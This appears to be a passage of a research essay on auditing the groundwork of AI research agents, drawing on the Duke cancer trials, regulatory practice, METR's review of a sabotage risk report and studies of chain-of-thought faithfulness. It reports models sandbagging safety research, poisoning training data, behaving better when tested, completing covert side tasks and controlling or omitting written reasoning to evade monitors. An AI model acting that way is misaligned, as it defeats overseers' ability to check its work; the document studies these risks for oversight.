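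Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured. The benchmarks average about 200 examples each. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, 200 examples have a 2% chance of including at least one case. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

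### What people still have to argue

Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, co-wrote an essay that considers what experiments can and can't do in this situation. *Automation collapse* compares three ways of using AI to develop safe AI systems. People could write the overall method and have AI fill in the details, let AI invent the method and judge it only by experiments, or let AI invent it and then check its reasoning as well as its results.

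The essay argues that judging by experiments alone saves people less work than it seems to, because they still need a reason to believe that their experiments would expose an unsafe system. That reason has to cover the agent, the environment it works in and the tests. People who have an argument that does this have in effect written a safety method themselves, with AI supplying the details, and they should examine it as closely as any other. Without one, they have to work out what the agent did and why it should be safe, which means examining its groundwork.

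Automation can still be worthwhile. The essay accepts that it could be much faster, and an argument about a test can be far shorter than an account of everything the agent did. In the invented project, somebody would have to explain why medium-sized models predict large ones and why the scoring is fair. That might take a few pages, and the laboratory could reuse most of them for the next recipe instead of writing a new account of the agent's 400 choices every time.

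How hard this argument is to make depends on the research. Carlsmith calls the easiest cases "number-go-up", where people check whether a clear measure improved. Most of the study by Chen and colleagues is of this kind. In what he calls normal science, people also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. In conceptual research, people can't get a decisive experiment or a formal check before they need the answer, so they have to think and argue. He puts some work on threat models and overall safety strategies in this group, and considers people's record of judging such work fairly weak.

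Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic, because AI could do a lot of testable research on how to evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. This would give them some evidence about how it does on problems too hard for them to mark. The method fails if the model is deliberately misleading them.

### When nobody can safely try the real thing

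The most important test may be too dangerous to run. Carlsmith's example is giving a superintelligent AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it would. He thinks other experiments can still be useful, since you can be confident, before handing a friend a knife, that he won't stab you. But you need grounds for thinking that he'll behave the same way with the knife as without it. Those grounds are in doubt for an AI that might behave well only when it thinks people are testing it.

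The main obstacle to a fresh test of the large training run is money. The laboratory can't do the $50 million run twice just to compare recipes, so it relies on smaller models. The new recipe might win by three points on a small model and by two on a model ten times larger. If the advantage keeps falling by a point with every tenfold increase, it will be gone at a thousand times the original size. A reviewer who saw only the second comparison would miss this decline. To judge the trend, which matters more than the latest result, she also needs the earlier small-model results and some account of how comparable they are.

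### When the test uses the agent's own instrument

New questions don't help if the old grader marks the answers, because its bias toward long ones could make the new recipe win even if both recipes are equally good. Unless people or a simpler program mark the answers instead, the laboratory has to examine the grader as part of the groundwork. It also has to examine or replace the code that loads the data and the formula that merges several scores into one. A reviewer who plans to rely on a fresh test should therefore first ask which parts of it the agent built or modified.

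### When the claim is that nothing turned up

The memo might report that the agent looked for harmful side effects of mixture B and found none. Unlike the recipe, this claim doesn't give the laboratory a product to test. Its value depends on how thoroughly the agent searched.

Suppose there was a 20% chance of a serious side effect before the search. If the search would have caught such a problem 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%. The memo's wording could be identical in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know where the agent looked, for how long, and why it stopped. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, nobody could have seen how poorly supported the alarm agent's conclusion was without a description of the search.

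A laboratory can sometimes test the search itself by planting known problems in a model and counting how many the agent finds. This estimates the agent's detection rate, at least for problems like the planted ones. The laboratory can also ask someone else to search. If they find a side effect, the claim is refuted, but if they find nothing, the reviewer has to ask the same questions about the second search.

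### When the agent may have dropped something better

A test of the new recipe against the old one can't show that a third would have beaten both. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their searches, allowing only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel. For power-seeking, where almost all the original proposals had used the same approach, the winner of the new search did much better on Petri, though the novel method for flattery did worse. So the original power-seeking method could pass its fresh tests even though a much better one was available.

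A laboratory may reasonably settle for a recipe that is good enough. If the new recipe clearly beats the old one, the $50 million won't be wasted, and there will be other runs. But checking can also be relatively cheap. The agent rejected three optimisers after an hour each. If a medium-sized run costs $50,000, trying all three would add $150,000, or 0.3% of the price of the large run. The reviewer needs a record that the agent rejected them, but she doesn't need to know why. To find alternatives the agent never considered, the laboratory could give the original problem to a second agent, preferably one running on a different model, without showing it the first agent's work.

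## Where do regulated fields and AI developers draw the line?

Regulators in medicine, aviation and nuclear power have all had to decide how much of the early work behind a risky decision needs checking. Some of their rules followed serious failures. The failure most like the invented project happened at Duke University, where cancer researchers found a method that seemed to work and used it to choose patients' treatment before anyone outside could repeat their analysis.

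### The Duke cancer trials

In late 2006 Anil Potti and his colleagues at Duke published a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a patient. They started with a standard panel of laboratory-grown tumour cells, because data on how these cells respond to every common chemotherapy drug were already public. For each drug, they picked the cells it affected most and least and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then built a model to check a patient's tumour for the same pattern of gene activity.

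Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method and asked two colleagues, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, for help. The published description was too incomplete to follow, so the two compared the raw data with the reported results and worked out what the Duke team must have done. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes the mistakes they found, most of them simple.

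The Duke team reported that 23 of the 122 patients in its test data for the drug doxorubicin were sensitive to it and 99 were resistant. The original source of the data had 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones, which suggested that somebody had swapped the labels. The labels in the team's training data were certainly reversed, since the "sensitive" group included a cell type whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. A model trained on reversed labels would recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely to help. The test data also had only 84 distinct samples, one of which appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.

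Several of the gene lists were off by one row, so they named each gene's neighbour instead of the gene itself. After shifting the list for another drug, cisplatin, Baggerly and Coombes could match 41 of its 45 genes. The other four included DNA repair genes, which the Duke team had cited as a sign that the result made biological sense. Two of the four weren't on the chip the team had used to measure gene activity. A reviewer who read only the paper would probably have found the DNA repair evidence especially convincing.

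The predictors had also apparently passed tests on new patients. In one test, the predictions for the best-performing drug scored 0.943 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to recalculate it. They also found that the team had used three different formulas to combine single-drug predictions into one for a mixture, and had stated none of them, so nobody could tell which formula the test had validated.

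In March 2007 the two statisticians found that cells chosen at random gave predictions as good as those from the cells Duke had reported. But a failed test by outsiders couldn't settle the matter. When the statisticians criticised a related Duke paper on ovarian cancer, the Duke team replied that they hadn't done what it did and so couldn't comment on whether its results were reproducible. Baggerly (2011), in *Forensic Bioinformatics*, a presentation to the Institute of Medicine, said of the Duke team, "They don't know how the method they're using works, but they're sure it does." A new test can replace an explanation of the groundwork only if people agree on exactly what they are testing.

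### A review that didn't trace back

Duke began the first trials in 2007, using the predictors to choose which drugs patients received. Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials in June 2009 and published their analysis that September. Duke then suspended the trials and started an internal investigation. In November, during the investigation, the Duke team posted new data on 59 tumour samples. Baggerly and Coombes found that 43 had the wrong sample labels and the other 16 had the wrong gene labels, and reported this to Duke.

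The investigation nevertheless concluded that its results strengthened confidence in the approach, and the trials reopened in January 2010. The reviewers had considered the justification at a decision point and accepted it. According to Baggerly's presentation, they didn't verify where the data came from, and members of Duke's administration and its ethics board withheld information from them. The reviewers' report didn't mention the November findings. With more information, the reviewers might have stopped the trials without tracing the data. But by tracing the samples to their source, they could have found the wrong labels without relying on Duke to tell them.

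The trials came under closer scrutiny in July 2010 because of a dispute, unrelated to the science, about whether Potti had been a Rhodes scholar. Duke ended them that November, almost exactly four years after Baggerly and Coombes first reported errors. The two wrote in The Cancer Letter, a newsletter, that they had reported the exact problems cited in one Duke paper's retraction a year before it was retracted. Coombes and Baggerly (2012) estimated that they spent more than 1,500 hours working out what had happened, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

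Baggerly (2026) reports in *Rigor and Reproducibility* that the trials had enrolled 117 patients, that journals retracted papers, and that the patients' lawsuits ended in settlements. In 2015 the federal Office of Research Integrity officially found fraud.

Baggerly calls the case "pathological", and most research involves no fraud, but he had seen similar mistakes before. He and Coombes cite a survey of 18 gene-activity studies, 10 of which were impossible to reproduce even in principle. Simple mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot in a large analysis. An AI agent may mislabel fewer rows than a person with a spreadsheet, but if its data-loading code is off by one, every experiment that uses the code will be wrong.

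### Fixing the procedure before it reaches patients

The National Cancer Institute, which funds much American cancer research, asked for an independent committee to recommend how tests like Duke's should reach patients. The Institute of Medicine published the committee's recommendations in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). "Omics" tests measure thousands of genes or other molecules at once and use a computer model to make a prediction from the measurements.

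The committee recommended that researchers make available the data and computer code they used to develop a test. They should define the test precisely and confirm it on samples not used to develop it, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. Once they have confirmed the test, they should "lock down" the computational procedure, meaning they record it and stop changing it. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate the whole test, including the laboratory measurements.

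The committee says that only a test that has completed these steps should cross the "bright line" into a clinical trial that evaluates its use. If researchers change the test after that, they have to return to validation and get approval from an ethics board. A substantial change may mean restarting the trial. In exceptional circumstances, the committee would allow a test to enter validation without independent confirmation, but it warns that such a test is more likely to fail at that stage.

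This process doesn't require researchers to explain why a test works. The committee observes that a cholesterol test has an obvious biological rationale, whereas scientists often can't clearly state one for an omics test. It doesn't say doctors should avoid such tests, but it concludes that the people who validate them have to be more rigorous because they can't use biological understanding to spot a mistake.

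A laboratory could treat an outcome-trained AI researcher the same way. It could accept the recipe without knowing why the agent dropped the textbooks, if it had the agent's data and code, froze the recipe and tested it independently. If the agent then adjusted the grader or swapped a data source, the laboratory would have to test the recipe again. These safeguards would address most of what went wrong at Duke, but a fresh test wouldn't show whether one of the three rejected optimisers was better.

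### Where exploration is exempt

Drug regulation comes closest to the decision-only rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its good laboratory practice rules to the animal and laboratory studies that companies use to show that a product is safe. The rules require a written protocol, an independent quality-assurance unit and an archive of the raw data. They explicitly exclude basic exploratory studies done to find out whether a substance might be useful. A chemist can therefore try 400 compounds without recording her reasons, and the rules apply only once a company starts testing one of them for safety.

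Whether the rules apply to a study depends on its purpose, not its price or how important it later turns out to be. This works because a company doesn't normally cite a chemist's early experiments to show that a drug is safe. It runs new studies designed to test safety, followed by trials in people. Those safety studies are no weaker if the chemist picked the compound on a hunch.

An AI agent's exploration is harder to exempt this way because the same run often serves as both exploration and evidence, as the run behind result 7 did. To follow the drug rules, the agent would have to treat result 7 as a reason to run a new comparison of mixtures A and B, with a plan fixed in advance, and cite only that comparison.

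Companies also have a commercial reason to repeat early findings before spending heavily on them. According to Baggerly's 2026 slides, the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 apparent breakthroughs before taking them further, and only 6 held up. A company can decide whether to proceed by repeating a result, without anyone explaining how the original researchers got it. The 47 failures suggest that a company could waste a lot of money by relying on published justifications alone.

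### How much depends on the AI

The FDA has proposed a more flexible approach for evidence that comes from AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft, non-binding guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office uses, such as drafting documents, that don't affect patients or the reliability of studies. *The FDA* (Davies, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in February 2026.

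Under the draft, a company rates the risk of using a model by combining *model influence* and *decision consequence*. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be and how likely that outcome is.

The FDA gives two invented examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks that vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and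 the overall risk is medium.

The agent's memo would rate high on both influence and stakes, since it is the only evidence for a $50 million decision. If the laboratory's own staff compared the two recipes and marked the answers with a different grader, the agent's influence would fall, just as the measured sample reduces the vial inspector's influence. The stakes would stay the same, but the reviewer would have less reason to investigate how the agent reached each result.

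How much detail the FDA wants depends on this rating. It may request minimal information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk one, it may ask for everything on its list and more, including how the developers chose the model's inputs, what data they used and why they took that approach. These questions cover some of the groundwork, and they would apply whether people or an AI had done it. But they are about how the developers built a particular model, and the FDA doesn't ask for a history of every idea they tried.

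The rating can understate a research agent's influence. A company first defines the question that the model will help to answer, then rates the model's influence on that answer, but an agent can also influence the question. If an agent has already reduced five optimisers to two, a laboratory could compare those two without the agent's help and rate its influence as low, even though the agent had eliminated the other three.

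### When nobody checks a tool's output

Aviation engineers face a similar problem with the tools they use to make software. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept for software on aircraft, requires engineers to carry out and record many steps, such as reviewing code and checking that the tests cover it. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these steps, and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires, the engineers have to *qualify* the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use.

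Suppose a program writes part of an autopilot. Engineers have to qualify the program only if they trust it enough to skip some of the reviews and tests they would apply to handwritten code. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify such tools. It sets five levels of rigour, based on how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be and on whether the tool could introduce an error or only fail to detect one.

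Aviation's standard is a good test for shared instruments. The automated grader in the invented project replaces people who would otherwise mark the answers, and nobody marks them again. By that standard, the laboratory should qualify the grader before relying on it, perhaps by comparing its marks with experts' marks on several hundred answers of different lengths. It wouldn't need to qualify a tool that draws charts for the memo if someone checked the charts against the data.

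The same test applies to Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. An aviation engineer would want to know whether anyone had independently verified the repaired code. If someone had, she could ignore how the model came up with the repairs.

Qualifying the agent itself would be much harder. Engineers qualify a particular version of a tool for a stated use by specifying what it has to do and showing that it does it. They can do this for a grader, but nobody can write a complete specification for "recognise a promising research idea", and the laboratory may replace the agent with a new model before qualification is complete. The practical course is to verify what the agent produces and qualify only the narrower tools that its results all rely on.

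### Data from before the rules applied

Rules that take effect at a certain point raise the problem of how to treat useful work done earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this when it planned how to license an underground repository for highly radioactive waste. An applicant has to show that the rock will contain the waste for thousands of years, but much of the relevant data came from oil companies, universities and older government projects, which had collected it outside the strict quality-assurance programme that the Commission required for the repository.

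Throwing the data away would have been wasteful, and some of it would have been impossible to collect again. In NUREG-1298, a 1988 staff position, the Commission's staff described four ways to qualify such data for use in a licence application:

- An applicant can show that the people who collected it followed a quality programme equivalent to the required one.
- Other data can corroborate it.
- New tests can confirm it.
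- Independent experts can review it.

An applicant can combine these methods. The position also exempts facts that scientists and engineers already accept, such as the figures in engineering handbooks. An unpublished measurement by one oil company would need further support, but the steel table in the bridge example would not.

Of these rules, this one fits AI groundwork best because it allows for work whose importance nobody anticipated. The agent doesn't have to treat every run in week two as possible evidence for a $50 million decision. When the memo cites result 7, the laboratory can repeat the comparison, look for other evidence or have an expert review the logs. It can then accept the result even if the agent never gave a reason for the original run.

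Corroboration is less reliable for an agent's results than for old geological data. Two measurements of the same rock by an oil company and a university probably have different errors. Two of the agent's results may agree because the same grader scored both. A new test with a different grader would be better evidence, and repeating a small training run is cheaper than drilling another borehole.

None of the four methods can recover data that nobody kept, and they apply only to data that an applicant wants to use. If a geologist dismissed another site after a day's visit 20 years ago, the staff position gives no one a reason to reopen her decision.

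### What AI developers check

AI developers have borrowed some of this vocabulary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case for an AI model might start from the claim that the model can't cause a certain kind of harm, divide that claim into smaller ones and cite evidence for each.

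A safety case makes an argument's weaknesses easier to see, but a perfectly structured argument can still rely on a faulty experiment. If the laboratory turned the agent's memo into a safety case, it would be clear which claim result 7 supports, though somebody would still have to decide how far to check the work behind that result.

Developers mostly organise their checks around models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these checks typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework's assessment of the most serious risks covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also covers some internal deployments, where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight.

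A large training run can also be a decision point. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. The company was worried about what a model might do during training or testing. A laboratory could resolve that concern completely and still know little about whether the research behind its training recipe is sound.

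Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 comes closer to addressing such groundwork. It considers eight ways a model's actions could lead to a later catastrophe, including quietly doing poor work across many pieces of safety research and poisoning the data used to train future models. In both cases, the damage would start in the kind of work that a rule covering only decisions exempts.

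But Anthropic mainly addresses these possibilities by arguing that the model is unlikely to have harmful goals, that it has limited ability to pursue them unnoticed, and that safeguards would hinder it. If that argument is right, nobody needs to inspect each piece of research for sabotage. The argument doesn't rule out honest mistakes, which are outside the report's scope.

### What METR found weak

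Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the reasoning behind it, including three of the four general claims on which Anthropic relied.

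| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained as Anthropic now trains them are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
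| Opus 4.6's limits make it very hard for it to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepts that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it isn't sure that the assessment would have detected them. Models can often recognise that an artificial scenario is a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic hadn't analysed this in depth. METR also knew of some misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. The arguments about poor safety research and poisoned training data both relied on the assessment, so METR saw significant weaknesses in them.

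METR's other main objection was that Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees for evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Five had originally said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably soon would, but they changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The final count of zero in 16 was accurate, but readers needed to know how Anthropic arrived at it.

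METR's private questions exposed another problem of this kind. Anthropic had used an experiment called SHADE-Arena to measure how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. Similarly, if a reviewer of the invented memo finds a bug behind one of its 12 results, she should be more inclined to expect problems in the other 11, even if correcting the bug makes the recipe look better.

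Some of the evidence also came from AI. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in one group of tests, which gave Opus 4.6 a chance to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. An automated scan looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and people did a basic check that those tasks didn't seem more worrying than the others. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews like this scan, have people verify the models' judgements, and deliberately test whether its review processes catch problems.

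These recommendations would improve some of the AI-made groundwork. They amount to qualifying the tools and verifying their output, much as aviation engineers do. METR didn't ask for a general account of the research AI did for the report, and none of its listed objections concerns the evaluation code that Opus 4.6 helped debug.

METR also admits that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about the risk, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. The review improved the justification but came too late to affect the release decision.

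### Volume, speed and independence

Regulators leave a great deal of exploratory research alone and become strict when someone wants to rely on it. They then mostly require records, a fixed procedure and independent evidence, and seldom ask what a researcher was thinking. An AI laboratory could adopt the same approach, but the regulators who developed it could assume that research moves slowly.

Baggerly and Coombes needed 1,500 hours to work through a few related papers. In Anthropic's April experiment, nine copies of Claude did 800 hours of research in five days. A laboratory that audited agents' work at the pace of the Duke investigation would fall behind within a week. It took four years to stop the Duke trials, and a similar delay would do even more damage in AI research, because agents could build hundreds of experiments on a faulty result before anyone finished checking it.

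The comparison is partly unfair to AI, though. The Duke investigation took so long because Baggerly and Coombes had no reliable data or scripts and had to guess what the Duke team had done. A laboratory owns its agents' code and can log every run automatically. With a complete log, another agent might find a shifted row or a swapped label in minutes. After the case, Baggerly and Coombes made their own work easier to check too. Their group now writes most reports as documents that contain the analysis code, so that anyone in the group can rerun the analysis and get the same result.

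Logs and scripts are most useful for catching clerical mistakes. They are less useful for checking judgements, such as whether an hour was long enough to test an optimiser, and agents make those judgements much faster than people can review them. Drug companies can tolerate thousands of unexplained judgements in the discovery phase because a new compound then goes through years of separate testing. But a training recipe might go from an agent's first idea to a large run in six weeks. The AI laboratory has to decide how much further testing to require before the run, and each extra test delays it.

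An AI laboratory may also have no outside body that can require the tests. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report by agreement with Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication of the review, though METR says it wants to end that arrangement. Duke set up its own review, withheld information from the reviewers and then relied on their approval to restart the trials. A laboratory that investigates its own agents' groundwork would be in a similar position, with a $50 million run depending on the result.

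## Can an AI account for its groundwork after the fact?

Because a laboratory can log everything its agents do, it can wait until a decision is due and then ask for an account only of what that decision turns out to use. The procedure has five steps:

1. While the agent explores, software that it can't edit saves every run. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific papers with AI, lists what to keep: the version of the code, a hash of the data (a short string that changes if the data do), the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs.
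2. At the decision point, the laboratory freezes the record. The agent can still do new runs, but they go into a separate file, so the reviewer can tell what evidence the agent had before anyone questioned it.
3. The reviewer lists the claims that have to be true for the decision to be right. She starts from the decision and not from the memo, because the memo may leave a claim out.
4. She follows each claim to the runs, data and code behind it, and from there to the earlier choices they depended on. How far back she should go is a separate question.
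5. She reruns what she can and asks the agent about the rest.

Software already does the first step fairly well, but the fourth is harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, notes that experiment trackers don't force anyone to compare the log with the agent's description of its work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticizes today's logs for recording actions without linking each claim to its evidence. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines wrong numbers in AI-written papers, judging whether a log entry supports a claim is easier than establishing which entry the claim refers to. If the invented memo gives a score for mixture B and the log contains nine runs with that mixture, the reviewer first has to find the right run.

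### Tracing result 7

Suppose result 7 in the memo is that mixture B beats mixture A by three points on mathematics questions. The reviewer finds six runs for this result in the frozen record, three for each mixture. She recalculates the averages from the saved outputs and gets the same three-point difference, so the agent copied its numbers correctly.

She then reads the code. It stops training whenever a model's score hasn't improved for 200 steps, and this rule cut short two of the three runs with mixture A but none of those with mixture B. She finds another problem in the saved answers. Models trained on mixture B write longer answers, and the automated grader gives higher scores to those. Finally, she searches the record for other comparisons of the two mixtures and finds two that the memo doesn't cite, one won by mixture B and the other by mixture A.

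None of this proves result 7 is wrong. The reviewer trains mixture A for the full length, has a simple program mark the final numbers, and finds that mixture B still scores higher, but by one point instead of three. The laboratory can now decide whether one point is enough. The reviewer did not need to ask why the agent chose that stopping rule, because she could measure its effect.

### A link for every statement

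*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a research system that already provides much of this record. The company Edison Scientific developed the system, also called Kosmos, which takes a dataset and a broad question and works on them for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse data, others read papers, and they share what they find. In an average run, the agents complete about 200 tasks, execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a published paper or the notebook (a file of code and its output) that it came from.

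To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and had expert scientists mark each as supported or refuted. The experts checked statements about data by doing their own analysis, and statements about the literature by searching for papers. They weren't allowed to use the code or papers Kosmos had cited. For interpretations, which draw a conclusion from several findings, the experts assumed the findings were correct and judged only whether the conclusion was reasonable.

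| Type of statement | Share the experts supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

So every statement had a link, but about a fifth were wrong. Links help reviewers find the sources, but someone still has to check them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* similarly distinguishes coverage (whether people can trace a claim to a source) from soundness (whether the source supports it).

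Two of the refuted statements show why links help more with some mistakes than others. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice, but the expert found only a weak one and thought the agent had mixed up the values for some of the animals. Anyone could discover that by comparing the notebook with the data. In the other case, one type of fat made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice, 30.0% in warm mice and 30.6% in untreated ones. Kosmos took this as a sign that the brain adapts to cold by changing its membranes. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything. A reviewer could trace all three percentages to correct code and still miss the mistake, which lies in the step from the numbers to the conclusion.

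The 57.9% figure for interpretations may be too high, because the experts assumed the underlying findings were correct. If an interpretation depends on one statement about data, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. The invented memo's recommendation is also an interpretation, since no run in the record shows that a lead on a small model will last on a model a thousand times larger.

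The samples were small. The published percentages are consistent with 47 of 55 data statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations being accurate. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The experts also worked without the links, so the study doesn't measure how many of Kosmos's mistakes a reviewer with the links would catch.

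Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to that in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They built a system that tracks how each idea became a tested method and then a claim. They call it *claim drift* when an accepted claim doesn't match the sources, code or experiments it cites. Their audit found drift in 3.6% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the subject and the kind of mismatch. Their system did better than three others in every comparison, so building research around a record seems to reduce these errors. But at 16.7%, two of the memo's 12 results would not match their evidence.

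### What the record leaves out

Each Kosmos run produces three or four main findings, and each finding draws on eight or nine agent tasks. The reports therefore cite at most about 36 of the run's 200 or so tasks, and a reviewer who follows every link will learn little about the rest. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses, and that separate runs may not make the same discoveries.

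She can also open the other tasks, if the system saved them, and this can reveal decisions that the report left out. But she can't find an analysis that no agent tried. She may also be unable to tell why an agent changed direction. In a study of scarring in the heart, Kosmos's first attempt at one analysis failed because of several technical errors, and it moved on to another method without fixing the first. Code and error messages can show that it switched, but not whether it chose the second method on its merits or only to get around the errors.

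If someone asks the agent in week six why it dropped the textbooks, it may no longer have access to the conversation in which it did so. It would then have to infer a likely reason from the log, which a different model or a person could do equally well. A laboratory can improve on this by saving the agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works and before it gives an answer. The usefulness of that text depends on whether it reflects what actually drove the choice.

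### Do models report what influenced them?

Researchers usually test whether a model can account for its work by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and an honest account should mention the hint.

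In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training mattered more to this rate than its size. Earlier research that Young cites found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

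Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. A reviewer who reads only the memo could therefore miss most of what the agent wrote privately, which is a good reason to save the private text too.

These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Choosing training data is also quite unlike answering a quiz that contains a hint. The most relevant result for an AI researcher trained on outcomes comes from the earlier work on Claude and DeepSeek, where models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

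Another experiment compared the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions. If the written steps determined the answer, they should change with it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that they mostly didn't. The reasoning was almost as similar as when the model gave the same answer twice, and only the reason it gave at the end differed. GPT-4o was the one exception.

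Chains of thought seem to be more reliable when the model needs them to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model couldn't do the task without it, and others in which the model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the text to the difficulty of the task. An agent that spends an hour finding a bug probably has to write out its reasoning, so the text should be a fair guide to how it found the bug. Leaving out a folder of textbooks takes no reasoning. Groundwork contains many quick choices like this, and the agent's written reasons for them deserve the least trust.

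### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less *monitorable* than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a second model is less able to tell what Astra did by reading it. This is mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and sometimes none at all. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length.

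In a few tests the gap remained. In one, a change to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra was more open about the influence in its final answers there than Sol was. Young found the opposite pattern, with more candour in the chain of thought than in the final answer, so a reviewer can't assume that either is always more honest.

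Astra can also control its chain of thought, the text it writes while thinking. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly.

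When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during a programming task, a monitor that could see everything always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide reasoning that it has to write down. But Astra has to write down less than earlier models did. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Many choices in groundwork are easier than those problems, so Astra may not need to write down its reasoning for them.

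OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond a model's chain of thought.

### A sound reason that wasn't the agent's reason

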